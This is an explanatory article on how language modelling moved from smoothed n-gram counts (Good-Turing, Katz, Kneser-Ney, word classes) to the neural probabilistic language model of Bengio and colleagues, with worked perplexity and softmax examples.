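# Neural probabilistic language models and the move from n-gram counts to learned word vectors

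## Predicting the next word and scoring the prediction

A language model gives a probability to each word that might come next in a text. Until about 2000, the best language models got their probabilities by counting how often short word sequences, called n-grams, occur in a large body of text. Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003), in *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, replaced the counts with a neural network. Their network learns a vector, or list of numbers, for each word, and computes the probabilities of the next word from the vectors of the words before it. Developers still build large language models by training them to predict words, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026) explain in *N-gram Language Models*.

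A *corpus* is the text used to train or test a model. The *vocabulary*, written V, is the fixed list of units, called *tokens*, that the model can read and predict, and |V| is its size. Bengio and colleagues used whole words and punctuation marks as tokens, and their vocabulary for news text had 17,964 entries. Current models usually split text into smaller pieces, so that a rare word becomes several tokens and no word falls outside the vocabulary. The tokenizer of OLMo 2 1B, a small open model, has 100,278 distinct tokens, and tokens in web text average a little under five characters each, according to *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025).

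### From words to sentences

Next-word probabilities are all it takes to give a probability to a whole sentence. The link is the chain rule: the probability that several things all happen is the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on. For a four-word sentence,

P(the dog barked loudly) = P(the) × P(dog | the) × P(barked | the dog) × P(loudly | the dog barked)

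where the upright bar means "given". Suppose a model gives the four words probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4. (Real ones run much smaller; these keep the arithmetic easy.) The sentence then has a probability of 1/256. There is no approximation in this step. The chain rule holds for any sequence whatever, so the whole difficulty lies in estimating the factors. In practice modellers also treat the end of the sentence as one more token to predict. Without that marker, Jurafsky and Martin point out, the probabilities would add up to one separately for the two-word sentences, the three-word sentences and every other length, when they ought to add up to one over all sentences together.

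Speech recognition gave engineers a practical reason to estimate the probability of a word sequence. A recogniser has to find the words, W, that a speaker uttered, given the sound, A. Frederick Jelinek, whose group at IBM brought n-gram models into speech recognition in the 1970s, stated the task as finding the W that maximises P(A | W) × P(W). The first factor measures how well the words fit the sound. The second, which the language model supplies, measures how likely anyone is to say those words. *I will be back soonish* and *I will be bassoon dish* sound much alike, so the recogniser has to rely mostly on the second factor to choose between them.

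### Loss and perplexity

Of two models, the better predictor is the one that gives the higher probability to text that people really wrote. But raw probability makes an awkward score, because it shrinks with every added word and any long text ends up with a minuscule one. The usual remedy is to average. For each word that occurred, take the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave it. The average of these numbers is the *loss*, also called cross-entropy:

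loss = −(1/N) × the sum over all N words of log P(word | the words before it)

With base-2 logarithms, the loss is in bits. The four words of the example contribute 1, 2, 3 and 2 bits, so the loss is 8/4 = 2 bits per word. *Perplexity* is 2 raised to the power of the loss, here 2² = 4. Many papers use natural logarithms instead, which give a loss in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits) and a perplexity of e raised to the power of the loss. The perplexity is the same either way.

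A perplexity of 4 means that the model did as well, on average, as if it had spread its probability evenly over four candidate words at each step. Jurafsky and Martin illustrate this with a toy language of three colour words. A model that gives each colour a probability of 1/3 has a perplexity of 3 on any text in the language. A model that gives *red* 0.8 and the other two 0.1 each has a perplexity of 1.89 on the text *red red red red blue*, although three words remain possible at every point. Real text is much harder to predict, as Jurafsky and Martin show with three simple counting models trained on 38 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* and tested on another 1.5 million. The model that ignored context had a perplexity of 962, the model that used one preceding word had 170, and the model that used two had 109.

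Because the loss is logarithmic, reducing it by one bit halves the perplexity. The logarithm also means that if a model gives zero probability to a single word that then occurs, its perplexity on the whole text is infinite, however well it predicted the other words.

These scores mean little on the training text, because a model that had merely stored that text could predict it perfectly and be useless on anything else. Researchers therefore split a corpus into three parts. They use the training text to set the numbers inside the model, the validation text to make choices such as the model's size or when to stop training, and the test text to compute the final score. They should use the test text only once or a very few times, since repeated testing lets them tune the model to it by accident. From the Brown corpus, a mixed collection of English texts and books, Bengio and colleagues took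 800,000 words for training, 200,000 for validation and the remaining 181,041 for testing. From a corpus of Associated Press news, they took about 14 million words for training and about a million each for validation and testing.

Two perplexities are comparable only if they come from the same test text and the same vocabulary. The text matters because some kinds of writing are harder to predict than others. Using the same model throughout, Scheibner and colleagues found poems distinctly harder to predict than web pages or Wikipedia articles. The vocabulary matters because it is far easier to predict that some rare word comes next than to predict which one. In the Brown corpus, Bengio and colleagues merged all words that occurred three times or fewer into a single symbol, which cut the vocabulary from 47,578 entries to 16,383. Merging words this way lowers the perplexity even though the model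 has learned nothing more about English. If the vocabulary had only one symbol, the perplexity would always be 1, the best possible score. The same problem arises today with tokens, since a model with short tokens makes more predictions per sentence, and easier ones, than a model with long tokens. Scheibner and colleagues compared four models with four different tokenizers, so they converted everything to characters first.

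Even a fair comparison of perplexity measures only how well models predict the next word. Lower perplexity usually goes with better speech recognition or translation but does not guarantee it, and Jurafsky and Martin advise checking any gain on the actual task.

### Shannon's experiments

The mathematician Claude Shannon measured the predictability of English well before computers could. *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (Shannon, 1948) treated a text as the output of a random process that picks each symbol with a probability depending on the symbols before it. To show how closely such a process can approximate English, Shannon composed samples using increasingly detailed statistics. With 26 letters and a space, all equally likely, he got strings like "XFOML RXKHRJFFJUJ". When each letter depended on the one before it, the sample began "ON IE ANTSOUTINYS ARE T INCTORE". When he used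 whole words, each depending on the previous word, it began "THE HEAD AND IN FRONTAL ATTACK ON AN ENGLISH WRITER".

Shannon made the later samples using a book instead of tables. He opened it at random and picked a letter, then opened it at another page and read until he found that letter. He wrote down the letter that followed and repeated the search with that one. He noticed that the samples read tolerably well over about twice the span used to make them. He wrote that going further would have been interesting, but the labour became enormous.

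The same work defined the *entropy* of a set of probabilities, H = −Σ p log p. For a source of text, entropy is the average number of bits per symbol that the best possible code needs, which is also the loss of a perfect model. No model can do better in the long run, so any model's loss on a long text is an upper estimate of the entropy of the language. If 27 symbols were equally likely and independent, the entropy would be at its maximum, 4.75 bits per symbol. Shannon estimated the entropy of English at roughly half the maximum, using statistics over stretches of up to eight letters.

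To account for longer stretches of text, Shannon relied on people's knowledge of English instead of tables. *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951) describes a game in which a subject guessed an unfamiliar passage letter by letter and learned the correct letter after every miss. In one typical run, the subject got 89 of 129 letters right, and the misses fell mostly at the beginnings of words and syllables. In another version, the subject kept guessing until the right letter came. Of 102 symbols, 79 needed only one guess and 8 needed more than five.

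The number of guesses the subject needs for each letter can be used to estimate the entropy of the text. An exact twin of the subject, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could reconstruct the passage from the list of guess numbers alone (1, 1, 1, 5, 1 and so on), so the list contains all the information in the text. The entropy of the text therefore cannot exceed the entropy computed from the frequencies of the guess numbers, which is low because most of them are 1. A second argument gives a lower bound from the same frequencies. Shannon ran the game on a hundred short samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson, and again with 100 preceding letters known. The entropy lay between 3.19 and 4.03 bits per letter with no preceding letters, and between 0.6 and 1.3 with 100. He warned of considerable sampling error. The lower bound strictly holds only for an ideal guesser, though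 his rough calculations suggested that human lapses did not make much difference to the bound.

These bounds have held up surprisingly well. In *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English* (1992), Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues reached 1.75 bits per character with a model that counted three-word sequences. In *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026), Zhong, Sivan and colleagues ran a large current model, Llama-3.3-70B, on 925 stories from the online forum Reddit and measured a loss of 2.56 nats per token. That is a perplexity of about 13, or roughly one bit per character at three to four characters per token. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) used human guessers and found about 1.20 bits per character for Ukrainian, close to the 1.22 from an earlier English experiment, although both studies ran online and some players cheated or were inattentive.

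Scheibner and colleagues remark that developers now train language models essentially to succeed at Shannon's game. They also correct Shannon's conclusion that the entropy levels off at about 100 letters of context. The models' loss is within his bounds at that distance, but on web text it keeps falling slowly out to about 10,000 characters. Words far back in a text therefore still carry some information about the next one, which a model that looks only at the last two words ignores.

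### Too many sequences

Looking further back is difficult because there are so many possible sequences. Bengio and colleagues open with the example of ten consecutive words from a vocabulary of 100,000. There are 100,000¹⁰ = 10⁵⁰ such sequences, and a table with a separate probability for each has 10⁵⁰ − 1 free parameters, one fewer than the number of sequences because the probabilities must sum to one. A training text of 14 million words contains at most 14 million ten-word sequences. Each extra word of context makes the table 100,000 times larger, while the training text stays the same size. Because of this problem, called the *curse of dimensionality*, almost every long sequence in the test text is absent from the training text.

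The curse of dimensionality is milder for continuous quantities. Air pressure varies smoothly with altitude, so a measurement at one altitude helps estimate the pressure a metre higher. Words treated as entries in a list have no such neighbours. *Dog* is no nearer to *cat* than to *of*, and a table entry for one sequence gives no information about a sequence that differs by one word. N-gram models keep the table manageable by limiting the context to a few words. Bengio and colleagues instead turned words into points in a continuous space and used a neural network to fit a smooth function to them.

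A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, its *weights*, arranged in *layers*. The input is a list of numbers. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every input by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and passes the total through a curved function. Bengio and colleagues used the hyperbolic tangent, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. Without the curve, any number of layers would be equivalent to a single weighted sum. The results become the input of the next layer, and the last layer produces a score for each word, which a final step converts into probabilities. The weights start at random values, and training corrects them one example at a time. The network computes a probability for the word that came next, and calculus gives, for each weight, the rate at which the logarithm of that probability would rise if the weight rose slightly. The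 list of these rates is the *gradient*. Training adds to each weight its rate times a small constant, the *learning rate*, which lowers the loss on that example a little. At a learning rate of 0.001, where Bengio and colleagues began, a weight of 0.5 with a rate of 2 becomes 0.502. They made five passes through the Associated Press training text, or about 70 million such steps.

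## Estimating probabilities by counting short word sequences

An n-gram model predicts each word from only the n − 1 words before it, so any two passages that end in the same n − 1 words count as the same context. A bigram model (n = 2) uses one preceding word, and a trigram model (n = 3) uses two. In a trigram model, the last factor in the probability of *the dog barked loudly* becomes

P(loudly | the dog barked) ≈ P(loudly | dog barked)

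Modellers call this simplification the *Markov assumption*, after the mathematician Andrey Markov. It is false for English. In *the keys that I left on the table are gone*, the choice of *are* over *is* depends on *keys*, which is separated from *are* by six words. Engineers accepted the assumption because the nearest words usually carry the most information and short sequences recur often enough to count.

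The simplest estimate is a division:

P(w | context) = c(context w) / c(context)

where c(…) is the number of times a sequence occurs in the training text. Goodman (2001), in *A Bit of Progress in Language Modeling*, imagines a text in which *party on* occurs 20 times, once with *Stan* as the next word and never with *Tuesday*. The estimate for *Stan* is 1/20, which is surely too high, and the estimate for *Tuesday* is zero, which is surely too low. Of all the ways to fill in the table, this one gives the training text the highest probability, so statisticians call it the *maximum likelihood* estimate.

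Chen and Goodman (1998), in *An Empirical Study of Smoothing Techniques for Language Modeling*, work through a corpus of three sentences:

- John read Moby Dick
- She read a book by Cher
- Mary read a different book

Add a marker at the start and end of each sentence, and a bigram model gives

P(John read a book) = P(John | start) × P(read | John) × P(a | read) × P(book | a) × P(end | book) = 1/3 × 1 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 0.06

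The corpus does not contain this sentence, so the model has generalised a little by joining word pairs that the corpus does contain. But *Cher read a book* gets a probability of zero, because no training sentence begins with *Cher* and *read* never follows *Cher*.

A larger corpus leaves fewer trigrams unseen, but a single unseen trigram makes an unsmoothed model assign the whole sentence a probability of zero. If one trigram in ten in new text is missing from the training text, and the gaps fall independently, only about 12% of 20-word sentences (0.9 to the power of 20) have a probability above zero. A speech recogniser that relies on this model can never output the other 88%, however clearly the speaker pronounces them.

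### Repairing the zeros

*Smoothing* moves some probability from word sequences that occur in the training text to sequences that do not. The oldest method adds one to every count:

P(w | v) = (c(v w) + 1) / (c(v) + |V|)

The toy corpus has 11 different words, and the end marker makes 12 tokens to predict. *Cher* occurs once, before the end marker, so after *Cher* the end marker now gets 2/13 and each of the other 11 tokens gets 1/13. The sum is 13/13. *Cher read a book* rises from zero to about 0.00002, and *John read a book* falls from 0.06 to about 0.00008. (Chen and Goodman leave the end marker out of |V| and get slightly higher figures, but then the probabilities in each context add up to a little more than one.)

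Add-one smoothing has two problems. It moves far too much probability to unseen continuations. With a vocabulary of 20,000 words and a context that occurs 100 times, 20,000 of the 20,100 counts in the denominator come from the smoothing and only 100 from the data. It also treats all unseen continuations alike, so *Cher read* is no more likely than *Cher Moby*, even though *read* is three times as common as *Moby*. Adding a number smaller than one reduces the first problem but doesn't fix the second.

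How much probability should the unseen sequences get? The statistician I. J. Good published an answer in 1953, now called the *Good-Turing* estimate. Let N be the number of pairs of neighbouring tokens in a text, and n₁ the number of different pairs that occur exactly once. Take one pair out of the text and check whether it still occurs in the rest. It is missing only if it was one of those n₁ pairs, so n₁/N is a fair estimate of the chance that the next pair will be new. The same reasoning for pairs that occur r times gives a corrected count

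r* = (r + 1) × nᵣ₊₁ / nᵣ

where nᵣ is the number of different pairs that occur exactly r times. In the toy corpus N is 18. Sixteen pairs occur once and one pair, *read a*, occurs twice, so the chance that the next pair will be new is 16/18, or 89%. That is reasonable for a corpus of three sentences. But the corrected count of *read a* is 3 × 0/1 = 0, because no pair occurs three times. The formula is reliable only where the numbers nᵣ are large, and it leaves open how to divide the reserved probability among the unseen pairs.

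Frederick Jelinek and Robert Mercer proposed in 1980 to settle that division with shorter contexts. Their method, *interpolation*, takes a weighted average of several estimates:

P(w | u v) = λ₃ P(w | u v) + λ₂ P(w | v) + λ₁ P(w) + λ₀ / |V|

The first three terms on the right are the plain trigram, bigram and unigram estimates (a unigram estimate is how common the word is). The last term spreads its share evenly over the vocabulary, so no word gets a probability of zero. If the weights λ sum to one, so do the averaged probabilities. Modellers have to choose the weights on text that they kept out of the counts, because the plain trigram estimate always fits the training text best, and the best choice there would always be λ₃ = 1. The weights should also depend on the context. If *u v* occurs a thousand times, its trigram counts are more reliable than if it occurs twice, so modellers usually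 group contexts by frequency and fit separate weights for each group.

Slava Katz's *back-off* method of 1987 uses the shorter context only when the longer one fails. For a bigram model,

P(w | v) = r* / c(v) if the pair v w occurs r times in the training text, with r > 0

P(w | v) = α(v) × P(w) if it never occurs

The Good-Turing reduction from r to r* frees some probability, and α(v) is chosen to redistribute exactly this amount, so that the probabilities for each context sum to one. Katz left counts above five unreduced because large counts are reliable. In 2001 Goodman described the Katz trigram model as one of the most commonly used language models.

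### Why Kneser-Ney counts contexts

Interpolation and Katz back-off both fall back on how common a word is, and this can mislead. *Francisco* is a common word in American news text, so both methods make it a fairly likely continuation of any word that it has never followed, such as *on*. Yet it occurs almost only after *San*, where the bigram count already predicts it well. *Tuesday* follows many different words and is a much better guess after a new one. In 1995 Reinhard Kneser and Hermann Ney therefore replaced the number of times a word occurs with the number of *different words it follows*. In the form that Chen and Goodman recommend, their bigram estimate is

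P(w | v) = max(c(v w) − D, 0) / c(v) + [D × N(v •) / c(v)] × N(• w) / N(• •)

Here N(v •) is the number of different words that follow v, N(• w) is the number of different words that precede w, and N(• •) is the number of different word pairs in the text. The first term subtracts a fixed discount D, between 0 and 1, from the count of every observed pair. The term in square brackets is the total probability these subtractions free up after v, and the last fraction divides it among the possible next words.

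The words *a* and *book* each occur twice in the toy corpus, but *a*, like *Francisco*, follows only one word (*read*), while *book* follows two (*a* and *different*). There are 17 distinct pairs, so the last fraction is 1/17 for *a* and 2/17 for *book*. The table gives the probability of each token after *Cher*. Kneser-Ney uses D = 1/2, and interpolation weights the bigram and unigram estimates equally.

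| Next token | Plain estimate | Add-one | Interpolation | Kneser-Ney |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| end of sentence | 1 | 2/13 | 21/36 | 20/34 |
| read | 0 | 1/13 | 3/36 | 3/34 |
| book | 0 | 1/13 | 2/36 | 2/34 |
| a | 0 | 1/13 | 2/36 | 1/34 |
| the other eight words, together | 0 | 8/13 | 8/36 | 8/34 |
| Sum | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

For example, the Kneser-Ney figure for the end marker is (1 − 1/2)/1 + 1/2 × 3/17 = 20/34, since the end marker follows three different words. The whole sentence *Cher read a book* gets about 0.00009 from interpolation and 0.00014 from Kneser-Ney. (In real English *a* follows thousands of different words, so a corpus of normal size would not penalise it.)

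Counting distinct contexts also preserves each word's overall frequency. Subtracting D from the count of every observed pair lowers a word's total by D for each different word it follows. In the toy corpus, *a* loses 1/2 and *book* loses 1, and the subtractions free 17 × 1/2 = 8.5 counts in all. Redistributing these by overall frequency gives *a* 8.5 × 2/18 = 0.94, more than it lost, so its expected count in a text like the training text rises to 2.44, though it occurred only twice. Redistributing them by distinct contexts gives *a* 8.5 × 1/17 = 1/2, exactly what it lost. Chen and Goodman derive the Kneser-Ney formula from the requirement that each word's expected count under the smoothed model equal its count in the training text.

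The same formula applies at each level of a longer n-gram model. A trigram model discounts the trigram counts and falls back on a bigram estimate, which uses the number of different words that appear before each pair.

### Comparing the methods

Before the late 1990s, researchers usually compared two smoothing methods on a single training set. In the journal version of *An empirical study of smoothing techniques for language modeling*, Chen and Goodman (1999) tested all the common methods on four corpora: the mixed texts of the Brown corpus, business news, transcribed telephone calls and transcribed broadcast news. The training sets ranged from 100 to 10 million sentences. For each training set, they held out three more segments of 2,500 sentences, two to tune each method's settings by automatic search and one for the final score. The baseline was interpolation with a single weight for each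 length of context.

Kneser-Ney smoothing beat every other method on all four corpora and at every training size, for both bigrams and trigrams. Interpolation with separate weights for frequent and rare contexts generally came second when there was little training text, but Katz back-off overtook it on trigrams above roughly 50,000 to 100,000 sentences. Add-one smoothing was generally far worse than even the baseline. Because these rankings change with the amount of text, an experiment at one size can easily make the wrong method look best. Chen and Goodman also show that badly tuned settings can raise cross-entropy by a few hundredths of a bit to more than a bit per word.

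Chen and Goodman then sorted the test trigrams by how often each had occurred in training. They found that Kneser-Ney's advantage came almost entirely from trigrams with low counts, especially those that had never occurred. Even with 10 million training sentences, these unseen trigrams accounted for about 40% of the total loss. The analysis also supported the fixed discount, because the ideal amount to subtract rises quickly over the lowest counts and then stays nearly level. Chen and Goodman therefore used three discounts, for counts of one, two, and three or more. This variant, *modified Kneser-Ney*, performed better than the original.

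These gains carried over to speech recognition. Chen and Goodman tested 20 trigram models, built with four smoothing methods and five training sizes, in a broadcast news recogniser. Each one-bit drop in loss lowered the share of wrongly recognised words by about 5.4 percentage points. The best method's loss was at least 0.2 bits lower than a mediocre method's, which corresponds to a reduction of about one percentage point in recognition errors.

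Kneser-Ney kept its lead on larger corpora. *Language Modeling in the Era of Abundant Data* (Chelba, 2017) reports that, with five-word sequences on a benchmark of about a billion words, it reached a perplexity of 67.6, against 79.9 for Katz back-off. It can lose that lead when engineers delete most of the n-grams to save memory. *Voice Search Language Modeling* (Chelba, 2011) reports that switching from Kneser-Ney to Katz smoothing reduced recognition errors by 10% in a model cut to 0.1% of its full size. A likely reason is that the deletion can remove pairs such as *San Francisco*. A Kneser-Ney model then falls back on the number of different words that *Francisco* follows, which is tiny, and so underestimates the probability of *Francisco* after *San*.

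### Putting words into classes

Smoothing decides how to shorten a context that the training text lacks. It makes no use of the fact that some words resemble others. If *party on Monday* and *party on Wednesday* both occur in the training text, *party on Tuesday* ought to be likely too. Brown and colleagues at IBM, who published their estimate of the entropy of English in the same year, built this idea into a counting model in 1992. They assigned each word to one class and predicted in two steps, first the class of the next word and then the word within the class:

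P(w | v) ≈ P(class of w | class of v) × P(w | class of w)

The trigram version uses the classes of the two preceding words. Both factors are ratios of counts. A vocabulary of 20,000 words has 400 million possible word pairs, but 1,000 classes have only a million possible pairs, so each class pair occurs far more often on average.

In the toy corpus, put *John*, *Mary*, *She* and *Cher* into one class and every other token into a class of its own. The four people occur four times in all, and *read* follows three times, so P(read | Cher) is now 3/4. Every sentence begins with a member of the class, and *Cher* accounts for one of its four occurrences, so P(Cher | start) is 1/4. The remaining factors are the same as before, and the sentence gets

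P(Cher read a book) = 1/4 × 3/4 × 2/3 × 1/2 × 1/2 ≈ 0.03

without any smoothing at all. The unseen pair *Cher read* has borrowed its probability from *John read*, *Mary read* and *She read*.

A program can choose the classes. Goodman used one that sorts words to lower the perplexity of the training text, and notes that classes found automatically work better than parts of speech when there is enough text. In practice, modellers average the class estimate with an ordinary trigram estimate, because the classes discard differences between words. They give *Cher*, for instance, exactly the same continuations as *She*.

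Giving each word a single class describes similarity only crudely. Goodman's example is *a* and *an*. They follow much the same words, so they should share a class when they are the words being predicted. But hardly any word can follow both, so they should be in different classes when they are context. Goodman therefore gave each word two classes, one for prediction and one for context. This works for *a* and *an*, but words resemble one another in many respects and to different degrees. *Tuesday* is like *Monday* as a day, like *tomorrow* as a time and like *Francisco* as a capitalised noun. A single class can record only one of these groupings, and the model shares no information between words in different classes, however similar they are. Bengio and colleagues point out that a class is a discrete label, which their vectors replace with a continuous quantity.

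A model can instead let a word belong partly to several classes. Goodman thought this was promising but did not try it, because it produces fractional counts and Kneser-Ney smoothing needs whole-number counts.

### How far the tricks go together

By 2001 researchers had proposed many improvements to the trigram model, usually testing each one alone against a weak baseline. Goodman combined them. Besides Kneser-Ney smoothing, classes and five-word sequences, the combined model had three further parts:

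- A *cache* raises the probability of words and phrases that have already occurred in the same document.
- *Skipping* ignores one word of the context, so that *show Stan a good time* helps to predict the last word of *show John a good time*.
- *Sentence mixtures* keep separate counts for different types of sentence, such as stock-market reports and general news.

Goodman trained models on 100,000, 1 million, 10 million and 284 million words of business news, with a vocabulary of 58,546 words, and tested them on sentences from a later part of the same corpus. Compared with a Katz trigram model, the full combination cut perplexity by 50% on the smallest training set, which is a reduction in entropy of one bit per word, and by 41% on the largest. Because classes make up for missing data, they helped less as the training set grew. On their own, they reduced entropy by about 0.2 bits per word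 on small training sets and 0.1 on the largest.

Goodman tried sequences of up to 20 words, but longer contexts helped surprisingly little. With 100,000 words of training text, nothing beyond trigrams helped. With the full 284 million words, going from four-word to five-word sequences gained 0.06 bits, a sixth word gained 0.02, a seventh gained 0.01, and further words gained nothing. Katz models got worse beyond trigrams, because most long sequences in the training text occur only once and Katz back-off handles such counts badly.

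Gains in perplexity also did not carry over fully to practice. Recognition errors fell by 8.9%, and the cache, which had contributed most on small and medium training sets, did not help. When a recogniser misidentifies a word, a cache makes the same mistake more likely next time. The full model was also very roughly 32 times the size of a trigram model. Goodman could run it only by scanning the test text first and storing just the counts it would need, which a working recogniser cannot do.

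Goodman concluded, under the heading "Practical word error rate reductions are hopeless", that training on more text would probably help as much as all these techniques. The neural network of Bengio and colleagues was one of the few directions he called very promising.

### Counting the web

Another approach was to collect more text. At Google, Brants, Popat and colleagues (2007), in *Large Language Models in Machine Translation*, counted sequences of up to five words in as many as two trillion tokens, mostly from the web, which gave about 300 billion different n-grams. They spread the counts over many machines and used them in a translation system, where the language model scores candidate translations by how fluent their English is.

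Kneser-Ney smoothing was too expensive for them at the largest size, so they introduced a deliberately crude substitute called *Stupid Backoff*:

S(w | u v) = c(u v w) / c(u v) if the sequence u v w occurs in the training text

S(w | u v) = 0.4 × S(w | v) if it does not

Kenneth Heafield sums up the rule in a lecture as "Drop context until count is non-zero". The rule doesn't discount any counts, so it produces scores, not probabilities. After *Cher* in the toy corpus, the end marker scores 1 and the other tokens together score 0.4 × 15/18 = 1/3, so the total is 1.33 instead of 1. A translation system can still use these scores because it only has to rank sentences. Kneser-Ney gave better translations on smaller corpora, but the gap narrowed as the corpus grew, and translation quality was still rising at the largest size.

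Proper smoothing later became practical for very large corpora. Heafield estimated a Kneser-Ney model with 500 billion different n-grams on a single machine. Removing duplicate sentences had reduced the training text from 1.8 trillion tokens to 975 billion. *Estimating Large Language Models with KenLM* compares the original text with the corpus that Google had found too computationally demanding to smooth properly seven years earlier.

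### Where counting breaks down

Even counts on this scale cover only short contexts. A vocabulary of 20,000 words allows 3.2 × 10²¹ five-word sequences, about ten billion times as many as the n-grams that Brants and colleagues collected. Chelba reports that a Google voice-search model with 12.7 billion n-grams contained 97% of the three-word sequences in the test queries, 88% of the four-word sequences and 77% of the five-word sequences. Spoken queries are short and repetitive, so coverage would be lower for ordinary prose, and lower still for longer sequences. Chen and Goodman found that each tenfold increase in training text reduced the loss by somewhat less than the one before.

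Whenever a sequence does not appear in the training text, the model drops the earliest word and looks up the shorter sequence. Bengio and colleagues describe the result as "gluing" together short, overlapping pieces of the training text. The output can be fluent over any three words but incoherent over ten. Smoothing reduces the damage where the pieces join, but it cannot recover information from a dropped word.

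A count for one word also cannot help with another. Suppose that *cat slept* occurs a thousand times in the training text and *dog slept* never does. A bigram model then estimates P(slept | dog) from how common *slept* is in general, or from how many different words it follows. It uses the same fallback after *of*, where *slept* makes no sense, so the thousand occurrences of *cat slept* do not raise the estimate after *dog* relative to the estimate after *of*. Classes fix this only if the program happens to put *cat* and *dog* in the same class, and then the class estimate treats the two words as interchangeable, even when the next word is *barked*.

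## How the neural probabilistic language model works

Training on *cat slept* can raise the probability a model gives to *dog slept* only if the model's descriptions of *cat* and *dog* overlap. *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts* (Hinton, 1986) showed that a neural network can learn such descriptions from examples. Hinton used two family trees of the same shape, one with 12 English people and one with 12 Italians. The network had to complete facts such as who Colin's aunts are. Each person had a separate input unit, so the inputs for any two people were equally different. But the 24 input units fed only six units, so the network had to describe each person with six numbers.

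Hinton trained the network on 100 of the 104 facts in the trees. After 1,500 passes, one of the six units mainly separated the English from the Italians, another encoded a person's generation, and a third encoded the branch of the family, though the input contained none of this information. The network then completed all four remaining facts correctly in one run and three of the four in another. The test was very small, but it illustrates the advantage of a *distributed representation*, in which several numbers describe each item and each number helps describe many items. A correction for one person also changes the predictions for people with similar numbers.

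Others soon applied such networks to language. Elman (1990), in *Finding Structure in Time*, trained one to predict the next word in 10,000 two- and three-word sentences, which a program generated from 29 words. The network's internal states, averaged for each word, grouped nouns apart from verbs and animate nouns apart from inanimate ones. Elman credits Tony Plate with the caution that averaging over contexts can produce such groups even without learning. Miikkulainen and Dyer (1991), in *Natural Language Processing with Modular Neural Networks and Distributed Lexicon*, used several networks that shared a central table of word vectors and adjusted it while learning their tasks.

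In *Neural Network Approach to Word Category Prediction for English Texts*, Nakamura, Maruyama and colleagues described a network closer to an n-gram model. It predicted which of 89 categories, such as adjective or past-tense verb, the next word belongs to. With two words of context it had about 5,000 weights, whereas a full table of category trigrams has 89³ = 704,969 cells. When both were trained on 1,024 sentences, a speech recogniser got 86.9% of words correct with the network and 85.4% with trigram counts. With 30,000 sentences, the counts did slightly better.

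Schmidhuber and Heil, in *Predictive Coding with Neural Nets*, compressed German newspaper articles by using a network to predict each character from the previous five. With 80 possible characters, a table covering every six-character sequence would need 80⁶ entries, or about 260 billion. Their network compressed the articles better than the standard program gzip did, but ran about a thousand times more slowly. Xu and Rudnicky (2000), in *Can Artificial Neural Networks Learn Language Models?*, built a network to predict words, but it had one word of context and no layer between input and output, so it could capture little more than bigram statistics.

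Researchers in information retrieval had meanwhile produced word vectors without neural networks. In *Indexing by Latent Semantic Analysis*, Deerwester, Dumais and colleagues (1990) started from a table of how often each term occurs in each document. They compressed it to about 100 numbers per term with *singular value decomposition*, which finds the few patterns that best reconstruct a large table. In *Word Space*, Schütze (1992) derived vectors for 50,000 words from counts of what occurs near them. Both methods placed words with similar uses close together, but the vectors were not trained to predict the next word.

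Bengio and colleagues acknowledge most of these forerunners. Even the shared table of vectors had a precedent, in a 1996 network for predicting protein structure. The new step was to train the word vectors and the probability function together, on millions of words of ordinary text. In a shorter version of the paper, published in 2000, Bengio and colleagues tested whether this joint training matters. When they computed the vectors from counts and held them fixed, perplexity on the Brown corpus was 346, hardly better than a trigram model's 348. When they trained the vectors as well, it fell to 265. According to *A Study on Neural Network Language Modeling* (2017), neural language models began to attract researchers' attention only after the 2003 paper.

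### From context words to probabilities

The model consists of an embedding table and a neural network. The table, C, holds a vector of m numbers for each word in the vocabulary. The network uses the vectors of the context words to compute the probability of each possible next word. The context is the previous n − 1 words, as in an n-gram model.

A toy model with five words, two numbers per word and two words of context (n = 3) is small enough to work through by hand. Suppose that partway through training it contains the following numbers. (U is a second table, which the network uses at its output.)

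| Word | Vector in C | Row of U |
|---|---|---|
| the | (0.2, −0.4) | (−1, 0) |
| cat | (0.6, 0.2) | (0, 1) |
| dog | (0.5, 0.3) | (0, 1) |
| slept | (−0.4, 0.5) | (1, 1) |
| barked | (−0.6, 0.4) | (1, 0) |

Let the context be *the cat*. The model looks up both words in C and joins their vectors end to end, with the most recent word first. The result is x, a list of (n − 1)m numbers:

x = (C(cat), C(the)) = (0.6, 0.2, 0.2, −0.4)

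This lookup works like the first layer in Hinton's network, where switching on one person's input unit passes on only that unit's weights. All positions in the context use the same table, so *cat* has the same vector wherever it appears.

Next comes a layer of h *hidden units*, so called because their values are neither input nor output. The list of their values, with tanh for the hyperbolic tangent, is

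a = tanh(d + Hx)

Here H is a table with one row of (n − 1)m weights for each hidden unit, and d is a list of h constants. Give the toy model two hidden units, with rows (1, 0, 0, −1) and (−1, 1, 0, 0) in H and the constants 0 and −0.1 in d. Their values are

a₁ = tanh(0 + 0.6 + 0.4) = tanh(1.0) = 0.762

a₂ = tanh(−0.1 − 0.6 + 0.2) = tanh(−0.5) = −0.462

H has separate weights for each position, so word order matters even though a word's vector is the same in every position. For example, *the cat* and *cat the* give different hidden values.

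The last layer gives every word in the vocabulary a score. Bengio and colleagues write the whole computation in one line:

y = b + Wx + U tanh(d + Hx)

The list y contains |V| scores, one per word. For each word, U has a row of h weights and b has a constant, which can reflect how common the word is. The toy model omits the optional term Wx and sets b to zero, so the score of *slept* is 1 × 0.762 + 1 × (−0.462), which is 0.299 when calculated from the unrounded values.

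Scores can be negative and need not add up to anything in particular. The *softmax* function turns them into probabilities by raising e, about 2.718, to the power of each score and dividing by the total:

P(word i | context) = e^(yᵢ) / Σⱼ e^(yⱼ)

| Word | Score | e^score | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| the | −0.762 | 0.467 | 0.089 |
| cat | −0.462 | 0.630 | 0.121 |
| dog | −0.462 | 0.630 | 0.121 |
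| slept | 0.299 | 1.349 | 0.259 |
| barked | 0.762 | 2.142 | 0.410 |
| Sum | | 5.218 | 1.000 |

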